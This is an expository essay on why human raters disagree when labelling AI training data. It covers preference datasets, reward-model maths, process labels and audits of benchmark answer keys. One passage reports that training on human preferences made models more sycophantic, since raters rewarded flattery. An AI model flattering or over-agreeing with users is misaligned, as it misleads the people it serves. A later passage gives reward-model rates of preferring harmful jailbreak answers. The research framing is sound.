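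Prescriptive labelling has a different problem because rules need interpreting. Developers increasingly publish specifications that set out how a model should behave. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested rules of this kind by having several language models judge whether the rules applied to a range of scenarios. The models disagreed about two of the rules in more than 85% of scenarios. One called for answers that "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other called for recognition of a right to equality and fair treatment.

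Those are the most striking cases, and the judges were models, so we can't assume that people would split as often. Such wording can still lead to disagreement. An answer about tenancy law doesn't obviously indicate any desire concerning humanity, so a strict judge might fail it while a lenient one passes it.

The researchers borrow a remedy from the law. Courts use some methods of reading statutes that stick to the text and others that look to its purpose, and the researchers give their judges instructions of both kinds. A labelling team could likewise tell raters whether to read a rule broadly or narrowly. It could also publish decided cases with reasons, so that the next rater who gets a case about an absent landlord can see how the rule applied to the last one.

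### Whether to keep the disagreement

Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that datasets should preserve disagreement between raters as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They believe this disagreement reflects the variety of human values, so it would be worth keeping even if it didn't improve a model's performance. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained less than a quarter of the disagreement.

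However, not all of the other three quarters are conflicts of values. Xu, Santosh and Plank count real ambiguity, as well as subjectivity, as variation worth preserving, but preserving the disagreement over the tenant who never says where she lives does nothing for pluralism.

A more practical objection is that an assistant often has to give one answer. One reply is an analogy to courts, which issue a single binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A dataset can store a final label along with the individual votes and reasons. This works well for the dataset, but a user who sees only the assistant's answer doesn't see the dissent.

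Some preferences probably don't deserve to be preserved. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants gave higher scores to answers that flattered them or agreed with them too readily, even after the researchers accounted for length. Training on preferences made the models more sycophantic. People may sincerely like flattery and still not want an assistant that flatters them, so even accurately recorded choices don't always reflect their values. Kirk and colleagues had already asked, about the original PRISM data, whether there should be limits on what counts as legitimate feedback.

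The main reason to settle contested items by a published rule is accountability. If the rule is that the assistant takes the user's side, a landlords' association can read it, object to it and ask for a change, whereas nobody can argue with an unexplained majority of five anonymous raters. However, the people who write the rule may put their own values into it and call the matter settled. Publishing the votes cast before the rule existed helps guard against this, because readers can see how many of those votes the rule overrides.

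Those votes should be broken down by group where possible, even though groups predict individuals badly, because the average can improve while a minority becomes worse off. When Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose a model for the whole US sample, all-White panels seemed to do slightly better for the average person than representative panels did, but non-White participants were worse off.

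The strongest objection to this area of research is that a team that wrote vague instructions, or hired people who didn't read them, can excuse the resulting disagreement as a difference in values. Some definitions of subjectivity make this easy. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict which arguments people will interpret differently, and it counts an argument as subjective if even one of the four raters labels it differently from the others. A single rater's mistake is therefore enough to make a clear case count as subjective.

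Defenders of preserving disagreement accept that error exists, but they have no reliable way to remove it. Aroyo and colleagues write that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and bad items. Prabhakaran and colleagues say much the same about "good" and "bad" disagreement. Removing suspicious raters doesn't solve the problem either. Bazaid and Zubiaga's first pilot admitted anyone who lived in the right country, and some participants' labels diverged markedly from the rest. The team then also required raters to have been born there and to hold its nationality. That may have removed people who didn't understand the dialect, immigrants with a different view of sexism, or both.

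So anyone who says that a split is about values should have to show it, and a split that hasn't passed the four checks should count as unexplained. Teams should still keep the votes, so that they can correct the labels if they later discover that the instructions were vague. If a team dismisses a real conflict as error and stores only the majority's answer, nobody can recover the minority's votes later.

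## Using split labels in preference data

Some splits remain after all the checks and second reads, and a team has to decide what a model should learn from them. Most teams reduce each comparison to a winner and a loser. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback, they do this even when raters answered on a five- or eight-point scale, because the standard training formula works on winners and losers.

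### The Bradley-Terry loss

The formula comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common way to train reward models. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

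A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and the team trains on every vote. The average loss is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P), which is lowest at P = 0.6, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the team stores only the majority's choice, the loss is −ln P, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so this item puts no limit on the gap.

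The gap of 0.41 is the same whether everyone weakly prefers A or two camps hold strong opposite views. Its effect on the language model depends on how hard the developer trains the model on the scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, the ideal trained model writes A with odds of e^(0.41/β) to 1. Those odds are about 1.5 to 1 (60% of the time) at β = 1, and 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, at β = 0.1. Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal solution.

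| | Everyone weakly prefers A | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A over B to each user | 0.41 for everyone | 5 for 60% of users, −5 for the other 40% |
| Votes for A | 60% | About 60% |
| Fitted gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| How often the trained model writes A (β = 0.1) | 98% | 98% |
| Users who would be better off with B | None | 40% |

If everyone weakly prefers A, writing A nearly every time is the right policy. If users are split 60/40 into two camps, the same policy gives 40% of them an answer they strongly dislike. When the split is over something general, such as whether an assistant should take its user's side, the same people get the answer they dislike on every similar prompt. Training less hard doesn't help them much. A model that wrote A 60% of the time, regardless of the user, would give the wrong answer to 48% of users (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6).

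A question from a tenant who never says where she lives can also produce a 60–40 split. The best reply may be to ask for her city, but comparing replies A and B can't teach the model to do that.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity, mood or instructions.

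Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. In an invented case where 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, users gain 1.2 points on average but vote four to one against reading about it.

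Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the other answers. This can produce surprising results. For example, we can add an answer C, which mostly defends the landlord, to the contested version of the tenant's case. The 60% of raters who side with the tenant rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% who care about fairness rank them B, C, A.

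| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer B now gets the highest score, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. B may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the team never decided to look for compromises, and the winner changed only because someone added a third answer to the dataset. Raters who understood the rule could also manipulate the result. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

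Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently, because the ranking then matches the average benefit to users. Scattered mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but camps don't, because raters in a camp favor or disfavor the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, since a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the rater cares.

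### What divides raters in real preference data

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of splits in two datasets previously published with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair and rated one answer slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness.

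The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes of divergence from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.59. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

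| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
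| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve individual tastes or ways of reading the prompt, and that the usual practice of treating disagreement as noise is mistaken. The figures for error match the "less than a quarter" that Xu, Santosh and Plank use to defend preserving disagreement.

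However, the last row covers mistakes in the models' answers, which some raters miss or take less seriously than others do, rather than slips by the raters. In one example, the prompt asks for an efficient way to find a certain kind of number, and the two answers name different algorithms, neither of which does the job by itself. A rater who picks the wrong answer there does so because the item is hard, not out of carelessness. Slips, such as clicking the wrong button, have no row because someone who reads the pair later can't see them. Any two answers also differ in length or format, so a reader who looks for a reason for the disagreement will nearly always find one. Only repeat ratings could show how many of these raters would have stood by their choice.

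The table is more convincing as a guide to what raters react to. The most common cause of split labels is response length, which is not a deep conflict of values. Many users could resolve this disagreement by telling the assistant how much detail they want.

### What reward models and AI judges did with the splits

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One version was trained on majority labels and another on every individual vote. The table shows how strongly each version favoured the response it scored higher in MultiPref pairs not used in training.

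| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% |
| Raters had strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |

Training on every vote made the model less confident about everything, but it was still as confident about diverging pairs as about agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 it separated the two slightly better, at 68% for diverging pairs and 72% for agreed ones. The calculation with ln 1.5 explains what happens to a pair in the training data. For a new pair, the model would have to predict from the text alone that raters will disagree, and a single score per answer gives it little room to express that prediction. If 60% of raters like long answers and 40% like short ones, the model learns a mild preference for length and applies it everywhere.

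The researchers also tested an AI judge, using the prompt from the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner for 73.1% of the pairs where raters agreed and 73.8% of those where they diverged. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge picked the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, answers that offered a solution usually won, and those that flatly said they couldn't help usually lost.

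In another test, on underspecified prompts, answers that covered several readings of the prompt averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked for clarification. An assistant that asked the tenant where she lives would probably have scored lower for asking.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. They used a reward model to find the most divisive 5% of prompts in the WildBench benchmark, 50 in total, and read them all. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the models that complied. Removing these prompts stops the benchmark from penalising a deliberate policy of refusing, but it also loses information about whether a model handles ambiguity well. Scoring them separately, against a stated rule, would keep that information.

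### Options for a split

A team has several alternatives to the majority label. The table shows what each does with a 3–2 split in favour of A.

| Option | What the model learns from a 3–2 split | Cause it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | Nothing | Slips or hard items that nobody can recheck |
| Weight by agreement | A wins, but the item counts for less | Slips |
| Allow ties | Depends on how many raters found both answers equally good | Ambiguous items with several acceptable answers, and absent preferences |
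| Soft label | A should win 60% of the time | Weak preferences that most raters share |
| Distribution of scores | An average score and a spread for each answer | Contested items and differences in taste |
| Rewrite the prompt | Nothing until raters judge the new version | Ambiguous items that lack a fact |

**Dropping** items with split labels takes the least work, but which items a team drops depends partly on how it asked for the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways, by scoring each answer separately and by choosing between the two. Two students labelled each pair. Large disagreements affected about 10% of the separately scored answers and 13% of the comparisons, but the overlap between the two groups of items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team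 using one format would therefore keep most of the items it would have dropped using the other.

Dropping the large disagreements raised weighted kappa from below 0.50 to at least 0.70. Removing the worst disagreements from any dataset is nearly guaranteed to raise agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are better.

**Weighting by agreement** keeps the item but reduces its influence. One simple weight is the majority's lead, which for a 3–2 split is 60% − 40% = 0.2. At the start of training, when the two scores are equal, a majority label with this weight pushes them apart as hard as a soft label of 60%. The soft label stops pushing when the gap between the scores reaches 0.41, but the weighted majority label keeps pushing them apart. Weighting therefore makes sense if the minority made a mistake and A is better. If the split reflects real disagreement, weighting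 only slows the model's drift into overconfidence.

Ties are more common than the usual winner-and-loser format suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref test set, most raters called the pair a tie in 141 of 500 cases. *Beyond the Binary* distinguishes prompts that allow several correct answers from answers that merely paraphrase each other. A tie is clearly the right label for paraphrases.

How a team stores ties affects whether it can tell indifference from disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts each MultiPref tie into half a vote for each answer. If ten raters all say that A and B are equally good, the item gets the same 50–50 split as one where five raters prefer A and five prefer B. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) leaves ties out, which avoids that confusion but discards those raters' judgments. Recording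 a separate count of ties keeps the two cases distinct and adds almost no overhead.

Soft labels keep the model from being more confident than the raters were. They seem to help more when the data contains more real ambiguity. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) tested them on pictures of handwritten digits. On a dataset of ambiguous digits, soft labels gave 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher accuracy than corrected majority labels. The gain was smaller on the standard dataset, where most digits are easy to read.

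Soft labels don't necessarily teach a model to recognise a split. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on soft labels for sexism, the models ranked disputed comments only slightly above unanimous ones. Their AUC for spotting disagreement was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple model based on word frequencies. Zhang and colleagues got much the same result when they trained on every vote. A soft label also can't distinguish between the two columns of the first table, because both have the same vote share.

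### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large gap with a wide spread would represent two camps, and a small gap with a narrow spread would represent a shared weak preference.

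The votes on one pair don't determine which of these is true. A 60% share only requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.25, so a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The model has to learn the spread from other comparisons or from richer labels. Zhang and colleagues used richer labels, counting a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Significant preferences on both sides then indicate a wide spread, while slight preferences and ties indicate a narrow one.

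| Reward model | AUC for spotting diverging pairs, MultiPref | Same, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry on every vote | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, from winners and losers only | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, from ties and strength of preference too | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | 0.65 |

The Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing. The fourth model, which predicts the spread, was about as accurate as the ordinary ones at picking the answer raters preferred. The best AUC, 0.65, is good enough for choosing which pairs to show to more raters, but not for deciding which items are contested.

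Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the mixture isn't given the instruction behind each label. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels alone, 77% with the harmlessness labels alone and 53% with the mixture, so the method detected the hidden difference in instructions.

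They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time when they used its average score. When they instead used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness stayed at 66%. Predicting the spread therefore helped only when they used the more cautious score. That caution suits safety, but for poems or recipes it would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

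An ensemble can also represent a spread. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* trains several reward models on the share of raters who preferred each answer, so that some can score answer A higher while others score answer B higher. Neither approach determines whose score should count when the assistant must give one answer.

**Rewriting the prompt** addresses the cause of split votes. A team could add missing facts, such as the tenant's city, and could settle many splits over length by adding "the user wants a short reply". Either change gives the model context that the original prompt left out. The team should also keep the original prompt, with a new answer that asks for the missing fact, because real users will keep leaving out details.

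### Why dropping splits and learning from them can both help

Removing difficult or disputed pairs improved results in some experiments and worsened them in others. The experiments differed in which pairs they removed and how they measured success.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries. One model was trained on the comparisons with the highest human agreement, one on those with the lowest, one on a spread of agreement levels, and one on a random sample. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the low-agreement model was the least accurate. The high-agreement model's scores correlated well with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.75) but less well with their ratings of relevance (0.51, against 0.74 for the spread model).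 Raters tend to agree when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on those pairs may learn only the obvious faults.

The low-agreement data gave poor results because its recorded winners were nearly random. In one example, 22 raters split 11–11, so any recorded winner is arbitrary. The experiment therefore shows that training on near-random winners is bad, but the votes themselves may still be useful.

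*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for filtering. If a share p of raters prefers A and the dataset records only "A wins", the recorded loss differs from the loss over all raters by (1 − p) times the score gap. For a 60–40 item the error is 0.4 times the gap, and for a 95–5 item it is 0.05 times. Pairs with large, consistent differences therefore do less damage. A correct soft label would remove the error, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating p to within 10 percentage points can take up to 97 labels per item.

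So they instead filtered the data by training a first reward model, keeping the pairs with the largest score gaps and training again on those. The share that worked best was between 40% and 60% of the data. With it, the final language models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 65% to 70%, from 80% to 90% and from 64% to 75%, depending on the starting model. Stricter filtering generally reduced performance, which they attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

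This filter doesn't necessarily remove pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models score the two responses in a pair as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree. On such data, selecting the pairs with the largest score gaps would keep many disputes over length and format, and mostly remove pairs whose responses the model can't tell apart.

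Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also used models to filter preference data. They trained models on half the data, measured their loss on the other half, and classed the pairs with the highest loss as difficult. Training on only the easiest 50% raised one model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 12.5% to 28.9%, and another model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The models trained on filtered data also tended to write longer answers, which may have helped them with the AI judge.

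Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. In their tests, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, which suggests that some of the pairs were hard rather than arbitrary. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs brought no improvement, so most of those labels were probably not backwards. But an ambiguous pair's label is arbitrary whether or not it is flipped, so this test can't rule out ambiguity. Treating every label as 60% likely to be right didn't help either, but that method sets the same target gap of 0.41 for every pair, however clear it is. Soft labels based on actual disagreement soften only the pairs with split labels.

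The strongest results for keeping disagreement come from a different kind of task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state what share of people would choose each label. Its reward is

H × (1 − D)

where D is the distance between the stated shares and the real votes, and H measures disagreement, from 0 for a unanimous item to 1 for an even split. One dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another.

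| Training on ChaosNLI | Distance from the votes | Accuracy on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority labels | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Vote shares, all items weighted equally | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Vote shares, weighted by disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Most of the improvement in distance comes from learning the vote shares. The extra weight for ambiguous items adds less, and it is puzzling that it adds anything. The training method compares several attempts at the same item and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. H is the same for every attempt, so it should cancel out, and its only effect should be that the model learns nothing from unanimous items. The remaining gain may come from variation between training runs or a software detail missing from the published formula.

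| Study | How it identified difficult or disputed items | Labels per item | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooding and Mansoor | Human votes | Two or more | Picking the preferred summary |
| Lin and colleagues | Small gap between a reward model's scores | One | Wins with an AI judge |
| Gao and colleagues | High loss in models trained on other pairs | One | Wins with an AI judge |
| Wu and colleagues | Human votes | 100 on ChaosNLI, 5–12 on the emotion datasets | Matching the vote shares and the majority label |

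Dropping a pair helps when the alternative is to record an uncertain winner as certain. With a single label per pair, a team can't build a soft label, and dropping the pair may be the best it can do. Wu and colleagues had many votes per item and a model that could output the full split. A chatbot usually has to write one answer, so a label showing that 40% of people would want a different one helps only if the chatbot can ask a question, adapt to the user or follow a rule for such cases.

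The effect of dropping a split item also depends on what caused the split. Dropping labeling slips does little harm. Dropping hard items can remove what a larger model most needs to learn, and dropping contested items removes the minority's objections without resolving them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows how easily minority objections can be lost. It filters out contradictory labels as errors and treats disagreement as legitimate only when raters agree on which answer is better but differ on how good each one is. It would therefore filter out the labels of the two raters who wanted fairness for the landlord.

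A fair comparison would train three models from the same set of pairs, one without the split pairs, one on soft labels and one on score distributions. The pairs would need enough votes and repeat ratings to sort the splits by cause. The evaluation would have to measure how satisfied people on each side of a split were, as well as the average win rate.

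## Using split labels in correctness data

Correctness labels often split because the question is hard and many raters got it wrong. This kind of split doesn't need a soft label. If 40% of raters believe a false mathematical statement, a model should still learn that it is false. But an ambiguous question, or one whose answer key is wrong, can produce the same votes.

### Asking experts whether they were wrong

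Rein and colleagues built a check for this into GPQA, a 2023 test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the scores. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the right field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they had full access to the web and spent more than half an hour on average. Guessing would have given 25%.

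An expert score of 65% could mean that the questions were hard or that many were bad. The GPQA team therefore showed the experts the official answer and explanation afterwards and asked whether they had been wrong. Discounting the clear mistakes that experts recognised raised their accuracy to 74%. A recognised slip, such as a dropped minus sign, shows that the question has an answer the expert could have reached. When an expert still objects, the question may be ambiguous, the answer key may be wrong, or the expert may not understand the explanation. The remaining 26% mixes all three cases.

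The gap between 65% and 74% is evidence of expert error, not bad questions. *Sanity Checks* gets this backwards when it describes the discounted questions as flawed.

The explanation used in the check comes from the person who wrote the question, and a confident explanation can lead an expert to abandon a correct answer. A team could reduce this risk by showing the expert an explanation for each of the two answers without revealing which answer is official.

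Most AI developers now use GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter removes many ambiguous questions, along with sound ones that were too hard for the experts. GPT-4 scored 39% on it at release, but leading models passed 90% in late 2025. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so a few faulty ones could now decide which model ranks first.

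### Labels for single steps

In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels for individual steps in solutions to math problems. Raters marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label let OpenAI's researchers decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) outlines the labelling instructions, which define the neutral label more narrowly. A neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to verify, but makes no progress towards the solution. A rater who followed that definition postponed judging whether the step was useful, not whether it was correct. Raters who couldn't tell whether a step was valid had no label for their uncertainty, since every step that was neither positive nor neutral counted as negative.

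Raters saw the final answer but not a full reference solution. OpenAI wanted to help them notice their own misunderstandings without steering them towards one method. But if the answer they were given was wrong, raters could end up looking for an error in a sound solution.

Later projects had to make the decision OpenAI had postponed. *OpenR* (2024) trained an open model on PRM800K and two other datasets, with every step marked "+" or "−". Other developers stopped using human raters. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common replacement. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right final answer.

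*MM-PRM* notes that these scores are unstable. If half of all possible continuations would succeed, a score based on eight of them has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The scores also fail to separate difficulty from error. A correct step in a hard problem scores low if the model can't finish the proof, and a wrong step scores high if the model usually corrects it.

Even careful labels can conflict if two teams define errors differently. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a public benchmark for finding errors in solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A true but unproved claim is therefore an error under the first definition but not the second.

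The LeanPRM team thinks this difference explains most of its model's poor match with ProcessBench. At three successive points in training, the model flagged an error before the official one in 158, 236 and then 379 cases. We would expect this increase if the model were learning the stricter definition, but the team hasn't checked whether the early flags fall on steps that are true but unjustified.

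Usefulness causes more disagreement than correctness. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a model to search for documents and answer questions from them, the researchers relabelled 50 solution attempts using the AI labeller's criteria. Their kappa with the AI was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they provided "new useful information". The prevalence effect may explain some of the low figure if nearly all the reasoning steps received the same label. A team that needs both judgments should still ask separately whether a step is correct and whether it is useful.

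### What audits found in answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts in many fields to test AI models. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed to answer it correctly. That rule also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model's correct answer to them is marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter rejects 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the exam (50 out of 240). If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, it would rise to about 51%. Reviewers therefore need to check the remaining questions more carefully as models improve, but HLE's reviewers spent only a few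 minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The Decoder was reporting on an audit in which FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, checked the biology and chemistry answers against published literature. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers the physics questions, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the entire exam. Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU, an older multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and Vendrow and colleagues rechecked GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes a smaller check of statistics exams.

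| Audit | Questions checked | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | HLE biology and chemistry | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 HLE physics questions | 16 answers wrong or physically impossible |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 in HLE | 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| Gema and colleagues | 5,700 from MMLU | An estimated 6.5% of questions with an error |
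| Vendrow and colleagues | 1,319 from GSM8K | 110 removed as ambiguous or inconsistent, 10 answers corrected |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | 73 multiple-choice statistics questions | 2 wrong answers in the key |

The shares are hard to compare because the auditors counted different things. After FutureHouse published its figure, HLE's organisers ran their own check and got 18%, or 25% when they counted expert disagreement differently. The physics audit covered only 99 questions, so its result is compatible with a true error rate of about 10% to 25%.

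Zhai and colleagues' figures do not mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. Some of the 1,143 revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which nobody scores. The uncertain group also partly reflects what the auditors could check. They revised questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and classed questions as uncertain in fields where answers are harder to verify.

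Their breakdown by subject is more informative. Among the mathematics questions that didn't pass unchanged, 60% of the answers were valid and 37% were wrong, so there were very few that the auditors couldn't settle. In physics, fewer than 30% were valid and about two thirds or more were uncertain. Underspecified questions can cause this uncertainty. The physics auditors dropped 11 questions during labelling, including three about imaginary universes whose rules were too vague to give a unique answer. Another, about metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

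Even auditors can find it difficult to tell wrong keys from ambiguous ones. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. One HLE question was about how often a model accepts its own draft when it does both jobs. The original answer was "less than always", because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two jobs. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to "always", as the theory requires, and recorded the old answer as wrong, but it would have been right if the question had specified real hardware.

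Scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer the auditors revised. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Some of that gain may come from the method. The auditors used repeated attempts by AI models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so answer keys were more likely to change where models disagreed with them. The auditors work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, but the Qwen model in the results gained 8 points on the whole exam, about the same as the other models. The corrections raised all seven models' scores substantially but left their ranking unchanged.

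*Beyond Accuracy* shows a less laborious way to look for errors. It reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys, and the others were truly hard, depended on an image or referred to an earlier question that the model couldn't see. This method misses wrong keys that match the models' own wrong answers, so an auditor should also check a random sample of the questions that models supposedly got right.

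### When most raters are wrong

A team without a key can't rely on the majority's answer when raters share a mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limit. Let S stand for everything that raters have in common, such as a textbook, and let p(S) be each rater's chance of being right given S. As the number of raters grows,

P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

If 10% of questions touch on a misconception that most raters hold, the majority vote will be wrong on about 10% of all questions, however many raters vote.

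In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the surprisingly popular rule as a way around this. Each rater gives an answer and forecasts what share of the other raters will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that got a larger share of the votes than raters forecast, even if another answer got more votes (*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, 2021).

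In the example of the tenant who names her city, the legal deadline might be fourteen or thirty days. Suppose raters know that a popular website says fourteen. If the website is right, 90% of them will answer fourteen. If it is wrong, 30% will know better, but the other 70% will still answer fourteen. Before thinking about the case, everyone considers the website equally likely to be right or wrong.

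A rater who thinks the answer is fourteen days treats her belief as some evidence that the website is right, and forecasts that 81% will answer fourteen. A rater who thinks it is thirty days believes the website is probably wrong, and forecasts that 75% will answer fourteen.

| | Fourteen days is right | Thirty days is right |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who answer fourteen | 90% | 70% |
| Average forecast of that share | 81% | 79% |
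| Majority's answer | Fourteen | Fourteen |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Fourteen | Thirty |

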